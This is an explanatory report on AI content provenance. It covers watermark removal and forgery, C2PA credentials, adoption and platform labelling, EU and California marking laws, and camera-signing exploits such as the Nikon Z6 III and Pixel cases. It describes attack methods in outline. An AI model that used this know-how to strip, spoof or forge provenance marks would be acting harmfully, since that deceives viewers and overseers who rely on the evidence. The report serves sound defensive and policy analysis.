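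The researchers also tried the attack on three text watermarks in a small open model, but not on SynthID-Text. The average scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual threshold for suspicion. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the original texts came out only slightly ahead, but these comparisons included only texts on which the attack had succeeded.

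Much depends on the first assumption, particularly on what counts as equal quality. Zhang and colleagues imagine a student who needs an essay that would earn the same grade, whatever it says. But someone circulating a fabricated memo needs it to keep its meaning, which the theorem does not guarantee. Earlier attempts at paraphrasing, which tries to preserve meaning, had mixed success because they often left some marked phrases intact or made the writing worse.

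Zhang and colleagues reply that time favours the attacker, because better models are better judges of quality and can handle more kinds of content. Models' progress since 2023 supports this. But, as Delbianco and colleagues stress, the result does not make every watermark useless. A weak watermark can still catch people who copy and paste AI output, make large-scale deception harder, and help AI companies keep their own models' output out of training data.

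Watermarks can also be removed from images and audio. Young and colleagues cite research from 2025 that removed them almost perfectly with minimal loss of quality, including the winning entry in a competition on removing invisible image watermarks. They also cite a November 2025 study in which AI image editing broke watermarks designed to survive ordinary distortions such as compression. Someone who only wants to tidy up a picture may therefore erase its watermark by accident.

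Claims about removal also deserve some suspicion. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) cites a BleepingComputer article about a flood of "watermark removers", almost none of which can prove they work, according to its headline. Claude's detector is closed to the public, so neither the sellers nor most of their customers can check whether the removers work.

Forging a watermark may be worse for an overseer than removing one, because it creates false evidence instead of only taking evidence away. Young and colleagues write that someone who knows or reconstructs a watermarking method can add the watermark to content that never had it. Moving a pattern from one picture to another is difficult but possible, and machine learning makes it easier. The detector would then find a valid ID that belongs to a different picture. Dathathri and colleagues also list spoofing as an open problem for SynthID-Text.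 In spoofing, people produce text that carries the watermark of a model that did not write it.

A person incriminated by a genuine photograph could use a real watermark to cast doubt on it. They could ask an AI editor to make a trivial change to the photograph, and the service would add its usual watermark. A tool that checks only for the watermark would then correctly report AI involvement, and viewers might conclude that the whole scene was invented.

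Secrecy protects a watermark but limits who can check for it. If anyone can query a detector without limit, attackers can use its results to learn how the watermark works. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public. Digital signatures avoid this trade-off because the key that checks a signature cannot create one.

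### Combining the three methods

Young and colleagues also worked out what a checker could conclude from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed that an AI service generates and signs a file in a secure data centre and uses all three methods. The service stores the manifest in a database, and both the watermark's ID and the fingerprint point to it. They then listed the results a checker might get after various attacks and errors. For example, the manifest might be intact, missing or attached to a file it doesn't match, and the watermark might be undetectable or point to a record that is no longer there.

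They found 60 combinations by working on paper, without testing real files, and they describe the list as illustrative rather than exhaustive. Twenty of the combinations give high confidence that the file is an exact copy of what the service signed and that nobody has changed the provenance record. Another 10 give low confidence, 18 give the lowest level of confidence, and 12 support no claim.

The first route to high confidence, which accounts for 16 combinations, is a manifest in the file that passes validation, including the hash comparison. The checker can stop there, because even a missing watermark or a failed fingerprint match would not change the result.

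In the second route, which accounts for the remaining four, the manifest is missing, or the file contains one that doesn't match, perhaps because somebody substituted it. The checker finds the watermark, reads the ID and fetches the original manifest from the database. It then computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in that manifest. If the hashes match, the file is the one the service signed, and the checker has restored its history.

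Both routes depend on a matching hash, which a watermark alone cannot supply. Suppose an AI service generates a picture of a street protest with a banner reading "500 jobs", and somebody changes the banner to "5,000 jobs". A robust watermark is designed to survive such a change, so it still leads to the record of the original picture. A tool that relied only on the watermark would attach a genuine history to an altered image. Comparing hashes catches this problem, as well as errors in watermark detection, which is probabilistic, and forged watermarks that could lead to the wrong record.

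Fingerprints never raise a result to high confidence in this scheme because they match similar files, and high confidence requires an identical file. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for investigators who can compare the pictures themselves.

The second route gives a reliable result only when a file has lost its manifest but its picture is unchanged. When a social media platform re-encodes a picture, the watermark may well survive, but the hash no longer matches, so the result is low-confidence. An investigator could still use the watermark to find the stored original and compare the two by eye. Young and colleagues would keep such results out of public checking tools, or at least separate them clearly from the reliable ones, because people may trust them too much.

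## How much content carries provenance, and do platforms show it?

Credentials and watermarks help people only if files carry them and someone can see the result. Claims about adoption often mix four counts: organisations that have joined, products that can sign files, signed files, and signals that reach a viewer. Thousands have joined, but fewer than 1% of news pictures carry a Content Credential.

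### Members and products

The Content Authenticity Initiative grew from 4,000 members in late 2024 to 5,000 eight months later (*5,000 members*, 2025), but joining such a group is weak evidence of using Content Credentials. Meta has sat on C2PA's steering committee since 2024, yet in March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that Meta did not seem to be adding them to pictures and videos from its own AI tool.

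In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, and in July 2025 Sony announced a camcorder that can also sign what it records. Cloudflare, whose network serves about 20% of the web, can preserve credentials when it delivers content, but only if the site owner turns the option on.

A product that can attach provenance credentials may still attach them to very little of its content. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones add credentials only to photos edited with AI, so an untouched photo has no credential to show that it is real. PetaPixel criticized this in mid-2025 in *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. Google's Pixel 10 adds a credential to the photos it takes by default, and Google Photos displays it as "Media captured with a camera". When PetaPixel asked camera makers why they were moving so slowly, many said they were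 waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for the cameras.

AI image generators have moved faster. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) judged that 38% of 50 widely used generators had adequate machine-readable marking. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and a larger team made 17 files with ten popular tools and found machine-readable AI signals in 15 of the files. Six of the ten tools attached a verifiable Content Credential. The newer sample is small and leans towards big companies, so the two studies don't measure a trend.

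### Apple's separate system

In September 2026, Apple introduced its own approach, Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). Apple criticised systems based on C2PA for attaching provenance data only after capture. It argues that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can spoil the result without the viewer noticing, and that the data can link a picture to a particular device or person.

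In Apple's mode, the image sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's main software can access them, which stops altered software from substituting a fabricated picture. The phone fetches a timestamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and another after the shot, which together give the earliest and latest times the photograph could have been taken. If the photographer wants a viewable version, Apple's cloud servers check the signatures, process the raw data as little as possible and sign the result.

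Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the feature the most reliable approach to capture so far. Gregory works for the human rights organisation WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so it doesn't reveal whose phone took the picture. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and asked what the system proves if someone photographs a screen.

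The launch matters less for adoption than the iPhone's popularity might suggest, because photographers have to choose the mode and older iPhones don't have it. The mode also gives viewers a second kind of proof to check. According to Gregory, Apple has promised that other companies' viewing software will be able to show Reference Images, but only in the future.

### Signed pictures on news sites

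The most useful count of signed files comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the press. Every month its crawler, Metawatch, visits the sites of a chosen list of news publishers and downloads the lead picture from up to 20 of the latest articles on each.

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that the crawl of 1 July 2026 found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website, and without them the share is 0.16%. The other 11 came from seven outlets, including The Astana Times in Kazakhstan and The Kathmandu Post in Nepal.

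The AI company OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. No camera maker appears on the list, although an image signed by Adobe may also carry an earlier signature from a camera. The crawl contains no clear example of a news photograph signed when it was taken. Thirteen of the manifests passed validation. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one belonged to a picture that had changed after signing.

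IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images by 1 November. That is about 40 images, so a handful of publishers could account for the whole increase. Four again came from IPTC's own site, and this time all four failed validation for an unspecified reason (IPTC, 2026). If IPTC, which promotes photo metadata, can't keep its own signatures valid, ordinary newsrooms will probably struggle too.

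The sample has several limits. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that the November crawl reached 477 of the 554 sites on its list, and that some publishers may serve the crawler different files than readers get. A small site can contribute as many pictures as a national newspaper. The crawl leaves out video and social media, and its test would miss manifests stored outside the image file. But lead photographs are the pictures on a page most likely to keep their metadata, so the share among all pictures on these sites may be even lower.

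Metawatch cannot distinguish images whose credentials were removed from images that never had them, but ordinary photo metadata allows a rough estimate of how much removal matters. In November, only 9.9% of the images contained any of the standard IPTC fields, such as the photographer's name or a caption. If every original had such fields, and credentials survived publication equally often, the 0.54% of images with credentials would imply that about 5% of originals had them. Some originals surely had no IPTC fields, which would lower the estimate, but publishing software might drop credentials more readily than older metadata, which would raise it. Even so, removal alone probably can't explain why credentials are so rare.

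Some publishers do better. Metawatch found standard metadata on every sampled picture from the German newspaper taz. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, according to IPTC, and viewers can inspect the signed files on a special page of its website. Metawatch would not count these bulletins because they are videos.

### What platforms label

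Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label AI content in users' feeds by posting its own AI images and videos. In its first audit, published in October 2025, it put 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

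Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube as well. They checked for labels after 24 hours. The four platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

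| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |

The tests used different generators and different numbers of files, so small differences between the columns mean little, but Instagram's increase is too large to dismiss. Meta may have started reading more kinds of signal, or the generators may have started adding a kind that Instagram already read. The September test can't distinguish between these explanations, because every file with a verifiable credential also contained AI signals in other metadata.

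Platforms label real users' posts less often than researchers' uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 43 deepfakes through keyword searches, and only 14 had a platform label. Some of the people who posted the others may have removed the provenance signals or used a tool that adds none. An auditor who uploads a file straight from the generator tests the easiest case.

C2PA (2026) reported in July that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, hidden watermarks and labels added by creators, so it doesn't show how many posts carry credentials. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that creators had added 37% of the TikTok AI labels in their sample. The total also comes without the number of AI posts on TikTok, so the share that is labelled can't be calculated.

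### Where the signals get lost

Some AI-generated videos carry no credentials for a platform to read. The developer version of OpenAI's video tool Sora added no Content Credentials in October 2025, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In the September 2026 test, Luma's files had only a visible watermark. YouTube labelled the Luma video anyway, possibly using an internal detection system it introduced in May, so a label does not prove that a platform read a credential.

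More often, the generator writes one kind of signal and the platform looks for another. IPTC (2026) traced several of Indicator's March results to this cause. Meta AI used an ordinary photo metadata field to record that a picture was AI-made, while Google and OpenAI recorded it in a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read the ordinary field but not the manifest, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but its software handled OpenAI's simpler manifests and missed Google's.

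This is awkward for Meta, because the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* had said Meta was already using Content Credentials to inform its AI labels on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of signal. That would be an easy fix, because both already use the same vocabulary for describing how a picture was made.

Platforms also remove credentials during upload. The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it on eight platforms using default settings. All eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and it called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. One video is a small test, but a platform that preserves credentials by default should have kept this one.

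Little had changed by September 2026. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone. Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect the ones that remained, which fits the purpose of a hidden watermark. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, in ordinary metadata and a Content Credential. Someone who saves a labelled fake from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere will usually post it without the label.

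Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Even when a platform labels AI content, users may have to look for the label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, while the rest appeared only in the post's description.

### Checking with the generator's own tool

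A suspicious viewer can use the AI company's own checking tools instead of relying on the platform. Google and OpenAI both made this easier in May 2026. Indicator reported that OpenAI had launched a page for checking images, while Google had added SynthID checks to more of its products and said Gemini could also check files for Content Credentials.

In August, Indicator and WITNESS looked for dedicated public detectors at 13 companies with enough users to fall under a new California law. Seven had none. In 243 tests, only one of the six available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

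Routine changes caused some failures. The European Broadcasting Union, or EBU (2026), cites a July Reuters analysis that found Meta's detector missed some of the company's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the watermark. OpenAI's detector did not accept video. Most of these tools also recognise only their own company's output, so a viewer who doesn't know which generator to suspect may have to try several tools and still learn little from negative results.

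Legal duties taking effect in the EU and California may push all these figures up.

### What a viewer can infer from a missing credential

PetaPixel argues that once all real photographs carry a credential, people shouldn't trust an image without one. Whether this is good advice depends on how many genuine images have a credential when they reach the viewer. The odds that an image is genuine change as follows when the viewer finds no credential:

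```
new odds = old odds × (share of genuine images without a credential)
                    ÷ (share of fakes without a credential)
```

Suppose no fakes carry credentials, so the divisor is 1. If 0.2% of genuine images have one, as a generous reading of the July crawl would suggest, the viewer multiplies the odds by 0.998. If 95% have one, the multiplier is 0.05, which cuts the odds twentyfold. For a viewer who began with even odds, the results are:

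| Genuine images with a credential | Odds multiplied by | Chance that an image without one is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.998 | 49.95% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 4.8% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". This is nearly exact at today's coverage, where a missing manifest changes the probability that an image is genuine by no more than a twentieth of a percentage point. A manifest that is present can be useful from the first signed photograph, but a missing one becomes strong evidence that an image is not genuine only when nearly everyone takes part. Raising coverage from almost nothing to half of all genuine images only halves the odds that an image without a manifest is genuine, while going from 50% to 95% cuts those odds by a further factor of ten.

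Signing alone doesn't achieve that coverage, because platforms can strip the credentials. If cameras signed 95% of genuine photographs and platforms then stripped nine out of ten credentials, only 9.5% of genuine photographs would reach viewers with one. The multiplier would be 0.905, so a missing credential would lower a viewer's confidence that a photograph was genuine only from 50% to 47.5%.

Even if 95% of genuine pictures carry a credential, a missing one doesn't prove that a picture is fake. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are fake and none of the fakes has a credential, 495 of the 9,900 genuine pictures will lack one too. An overseer who rejected every picture without a credential would therefore reject about five genuine pictures for every fake.

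Platforms can also label AI content, which makes a missing label weak evidence that a picture is genuine. If a platform labels a third of deepfakes and never mislabels a genuine picture, a missing label multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 1.5, which raises a 50% chance to 60%. This small gain disappears for fakes whose makers take care to remove the signals that labels rely on.

Even when adoption is partial overall, a missing signature can be informative within a narrow channel where most content is signed. France Télévisions signs every midday and evening bulletin, so an unsigned file presented as a direct download from its page of signed bulletins would deserve suspicion. An unsigned copy from a social network would not, because uploading the bulletin there could have removed the signature.

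## What does the law require, and what are the objections to mandatory marking?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark what their systems produce. California, China and South Korea also have marking rules. These laws mostly help people recognise AI output and do much less to help anyone prove that a photograph or a test report is genuine.

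### Marks and labels under Article 50

Article 50 requires hidden marks from providers and visible labels from deployers. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. It must ensure that the system's images, video, audio and text carry a mark that software can read, and give people a way to detect that mark. A deployer, which uses an AI system in its professional work, must tell the public when it publishes a deepfake or AI-written text meant to inform people on matters of public interest. The article also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and covers systems that infer people's emotions or sort them by their biometric data.

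Suppose an advertising agency in Lyon uses an American company's image generator to make a realistic picture of a famous cyclist. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the American company must mark the picture and the agency must label it. The agency's designer has no separate duty, and neither does a social network that merely hosts the picture, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks. A private person who makes a deepfake for non-professional reasons doesn't have to label it. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

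Both duties exempt uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. Providers also don't have to mark standard edits or changes that don't substantially alter the user's material. A newspaper can publish AI-written text without a label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, but the provider of the text generator still has to mark the text. Deepfakes in obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure, for example in a film's end credits.

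The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000.

Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, as Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The delay didn't apply to labels, which deployers have had to add since August. When Rijsbosch and colleagues tested generators and platforms in September, many generators could still lawfully leave their output unmarked, so the test can't show whether the law works.

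### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible, but lets providers choose the method. On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a Code of Practice with more detailed guidance. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, signing is voluntary, and the Code adds no duties beyond the Act. Companies that sign get a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the law firm DLA Piper cautions in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

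For most content, the Code requires two layers of marking. The first is digitally signed metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content, with a timestamp if the time is available to the system. The Code doesn't specify a technology, but IPTC considers C2PA the only one that meets the description. The second layer is a hidden watermark. Providers can add fingerprinting or keep a log of their output, but neither can replace the required layers. Free-form text has no place for metadata, so one layer is enough, and companies such as Anthropic watermark it through the choice of words.

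Signatories must also avoid removing existing marks. If a user uploads a marked picture and asks an AI editor to change the sky, the editor must keep the metadata mark where technically feasible. Providers' terms of use must forbid customers from deliberately removing marks, and signatories may not sell or advertise tools for doing so.

Each provider has to offer a detector as software, an online service or a public specification that others can build on. Detection is normally free. A smaller provider may charge a reasonable fee to a user who sends a burdensome number of requests, but never to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society groups. Providers may limit access to text detectors to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable.

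By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that viewers no longer have to try one company's tool after another. IPTC describes two ways to do this. A shared standard could send each query to the right detector, or the content could carry a public signpost identifying which detector to use. The second would be simpler for viewers, but a signpost that anyone can read may be easier for a forger to find and copy.

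Deployers that sign the Code agree to put labels where people will notice them, such as the top corner of a picture. They can use a free EU icon based on the letters "AI". Audio needs a spoken notice at the start, and long or live video should repeat the label for people who join late.

### Who has signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November, 266 had signed. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers that signed include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

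The list does not include Amazon, Apple, Adobe, TikTok, X, the image generator Midjourney or the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Their absence doesn't mean they reject marking. Adobe, Amazon and TikTok belong to C2PA, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple and ElevenLabs among the companies working with Google on provenance tools.

According to the European Commission, a company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties but has to show that its own measures are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them case by case. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It can also expect more requests for information. The large companies missing from the list have the resources for this, so it matters more whether their marks will work with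 the shared detection that signatories have to build by February.

### California's three stages

California's AI Transparency Act covers platforms and cameras as well as generators. Young and colleagues gave the following timetable in January 2026, when the process of amending the act was still under way:

- From August 2026, providers of generative AI must put a hidden disclosure in their output, with details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the creation date. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a detection tool.
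- From January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Sites that distribute generative AI systems may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required disclosures.
- From January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must give users the option of adding provenance data to what they record. This applies only to devices produced for sale in California from then on.

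The duty on platforms may matter most, because many platforms strip credentials during upload, and the EU's rules still allow those that only host content to do so. Large companies may find it easier to preserve credentials everywhere than only for Californians, though the act does not require them to.

### Rules in China, South Korea and India

China's rules on "deep synthesis" require providers to attach symbols to AI-generated or edited content, keep logs, and add conspicuous labels where the content might mislead the public. They also forbid anyone, including ordinary users, to delete, alter or hide the labels.

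South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires providers to indicate when generative AI produced a result. If the result is a voice, image or video that is hard to distinguish from reality, they must tell users clearly that AI generated it, with some exceptions.

Young and colleagues listed India's rules as still proposed that month. The draft would require either a prominent label or a permanent identifier covering 10% of a picture's area or a recording's length. Large social media platforms would have to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical means to check the answers.

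### Marks that are hard to remove

California law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, write that this is not technically feasible. Novices can remove visible marks with ordinary AI editing tools, and skilled attackers can remove even the best invisible marks.

Part of the reply is that the act requires such permanence only "to the extent technically feasible". The EU's rule has a similar limit. The Commission's guidelines don't require providers to use methods that nobody has developed yet, but do require them to keep up as methods improve. A company can therefore comply by using the best available watermark, even though experts can defeat it.

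This answers the legal objection, but a practical one remains. People who hear that the law requires near-permanent marks may conclude that an unmarked picture must be real. Young and colleagues also worry about the requirement that platforms show provenance data in any widely adopted format, because this could include ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit. A platform might then present forged metadata as evidence. However, the act limits the display to data that "reliably indicates" how the content originated, so a platform could argue for leaving out unsigned metadata. Showing it separately from signed credentials would be safer.

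### Journalists and their sources

A signed record can reveal more than its owner intended. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and she enters her name and email address during setup. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

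Removing names would not fully solve the problem. WITNESS also describes how someone could map an activist photographer's movements by combining the times, places and device identifiers in months of published work, even if each file revealed little. An online service for checking credentials may also record what its users looked at.

The World Privacy Forum, a research group, raises similar concerns in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025). The paper notes that the standard lets people redact sensitive data and calls for its use to be opt-in, but that products may override these protections. C2PA's own study of possible harms recognises that people could lose control of personal information.

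The Commission replies that Article 50 focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". Under its guidelines, providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection, and must follow EU data protection law. California's hidden disclosure identifies the AI provider and system. An AI image can therefore carry everything these marking rules require without naming the person who typed the prompt.

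This answers the objection well for AI output, but it doesn't help the filmmaker, who used no AI. Her name was attached because of a distributor's requirement and a default setting. Marking laws could still make her situation more common by pushing software makers to adopt C2PA, so the defaults matter a great deal. An exporter that left out identity unless the user added it each time would have protected her. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules and wants safeguards of this kind rather than an end to marking.

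### Genuine footage without credentials

A witness with an old phone can't sign a video, and one who fears arrest may remove the credential. Kaye and Dixon point out that C2PA-based systems can treat content as less trustworthy when it lacks C2PA data. If credentials come to be expected, people with cheap devices or good reasons to stay anonymous will find it harder to be believed.

Neither Article 50 nor California's act requires genuine footage to carry a credential. As long as few genuine pictures have one, viewers can infer almost nothing from its absence, but they can infer more as adoption grows.

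If a witness's phone can't sign pictures, a missing credential shouldn't change the odds that her picture is genuine. This holds even if most genuine pictures have credentials, because none from phones like hers do. An investigator who can establish which phone she used can take this into account. Forgers can also claim to own old phones, so the claim needs checking, and people scrolling through a feed can't check it. Young and colleagues recommend further research, agreement on how to display provenance, and public education to keep people from discrediting authentic media. The witness's picture would still lack a credential, but these measures may help.

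### Translation, light editing and fabrication

Masnick also objects to labels that show only whether somebody used AI. Non-native English speakers and some disabled people use AI to express their own thoughts, and such a label puts their writing in the same category as an invented news story.

On paper, the EU's exceptions deal with much of this. The Commission's guidelines exempt grammar correction, translation, transcription, and assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own input into speech. Summaries need a mark, as do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Edits to pictures are harder to classify. The guidelines count deleting a background as a minor edit, but in a photograph of a driverless taxi blocking a tram line, the background may include the tram line. Deleting it would change what the picture shows, so that edit should presumably need a mark.

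The exception may help less in practice than it seems to. Providers don't have to mark translations, but they are still allowed to. Claude's translations, for example, carry the same watermark as text it writes from scratch. To switch the watermark off for translations, the provider would have to recognise them reliably, and people who want unmarked text would have a reason to disguise their requests as translations.

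More detailed labels could distinguish light editing from fabrication, and the EU icon has optional versions for "generated" and "modified" content. Meta signed the Code but warned that a growing array of labels risked "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land. A reasonable compromise would keep the visible label simple and put the details one click away. But people would still form their first impression from the simple label, which is what Masnick objects to.

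### Control of the trust list

Whoever runs a validator's trust list has some power over whose evidence people believe. A small news outlet or a human rights group could sign its videos correctly and still appear less trustworthy than a large company. C2PA maintains the main list, and its steering committee includes several of the companies the new laws regulate.

C2PA can reply that its standard lets validators accept additional issuers and that its list of approved products and issuers is public. The EU's Code doesn't name C2PA, and companies can comply with Article 50 by other means. But few people will change a validator's settings, so the default list will determine most results. If IPTC is right that only C2PA fits the Code's description of signed metadata, a private coalition's standard now has a semi-official role in Europe.

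Government control could be worse. WITNESS warns that, without any change to C2PA's specifications, a state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. A list with several independent operators and a published appeals process would reduce both dangers, although removing an issuer with compromised keys would take longer.

### What the laws leave out

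In the earlier example, a forger changed the number of failed safety tests in a laboratory report from 31 to 11. If people wrote the original, neither version carries an AI mark, and if the laboratory used AI to draft it, both probably do, so a detector gives the same result for the genuine report and the forgery. Only a signature from the laboratory would distinguish them, and the marking rules don't require one.

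Under the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 doesn't cover recordings and measurements that AI hasn't generated or manipulated, such as data from a robot's sensors or a vehicle's location log. It also doesn't require providers to keep a full history of a file's origin and changes. California's rule for cameras comes closest to supporting genuine evidence, but it takes effect in 2028, covers only new devices and leaves the choice to the user.

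The guidelines also exempt from marking much of what an overseer of an AI agent would read, including the agent's reasoning, web requests, source code and automatic messages to other agents. This makes sense because the law is meant to stop people from mistaking AI output for human work, and nobody reading an agent's log would make that mistake. The overseer needs to know whether the log is complete and unaltered, which an AI mark would not show. The AI Act deals with logs separately, in its record-keeping duties for high-risk systems.

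## How have signed credentials been defeated?

A signature from the laboratory would distinguish its genuine report from a forgery, as long as the signing system works as intended. Since September 2025, a photographer and several security researchers have published cases in which Content Credentials failed. They found weaknesses in the cameras that sign content, the rules for revocation and timestamps, the validators, and the way people read the results, but none of them broke the hashes or signatures themselves.

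### Cameras that signed pictures they hadn't taken

A camera's signature should show that a picture came from its sensor. Nikon introduced signing on its Z6 III in August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who need their work to be trusted. Eight days after the release, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it should have rejected. Nikon said it was investigating and that the feature was still in beta, although anyone with the camera could use it.

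Horshack's first picture came from a second camera that had no signing certificate. Within weeks he had a stronger example, a valid Nikon signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the camera had signed an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of it on a screen. Horshack needed a signing camera but did not have to extract its secret key, because one of the camera's functions accepted outside image data and signed the result.

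Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which a forger had no reason to do.

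The revocation also hurt honest photographers. Nikon told its early customers that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. With a trusted timestamp, signatures made before a key was stolen can remain valid, but Nikon's flaw was in the first firmware that could sign, so no signatures predated it.

Protecting the signing key in secure hardware has not always prevented forgery. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google, announced that the Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest level in C2PA's conformance programme. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image that a public validator described as an unedited photograph from that app. Buchanan had signed it on a phone whose operating system was under an attacker's control. The phone's secure hardware kept the key secret,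 but it signed what the compromised system gave it.

Buchanan also signed a video, which YouTube labelled as captured with a camera. Google apparently removed the label on the day the article came out, and Buchanan replaced the video with another. Buchanan had reported the weaknesses at least 90 days earlier and argues that Google can't realistically fix the hardware weaknesses in phones people already own. But a software update stopped the hardware attack on a Samsung phone, so updates may help more than Buchanan's argument suggests.

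After investigators expose one forged photo, Pixel's privacy protections probably make it harder to find others from the same phone. According to Google (2025), no two pictures share a public key, so nobody, including Google, can use the credentials to link one picture to another. This also protects people like the filmmaker who wanted to stay anonymous.

### The five security goals

The broadest study of C2PA's weaknesses comes from Golaszewski and colleagues, a team led from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one co-author at the US National Security Agency. They analysed version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme. They judged them against five goals:

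1. **Claim integrity:** validators can detect tampering with a credential.
2. **Weak file integrity:** validators can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion ranges.
3. **Timestamp agreement:** the signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp.
4. **Validator consistency:** validators that use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists reach the same result.
5. **Strong file integrity:** validators can detect a change to any part of the file, including its ordinary metadata.

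C2PA claims only the first two of the five. The researchers added the other three because they consider them essential to any trustworthy provenance system, and they conclude that C2PA achieves none of them, including the two it claims.

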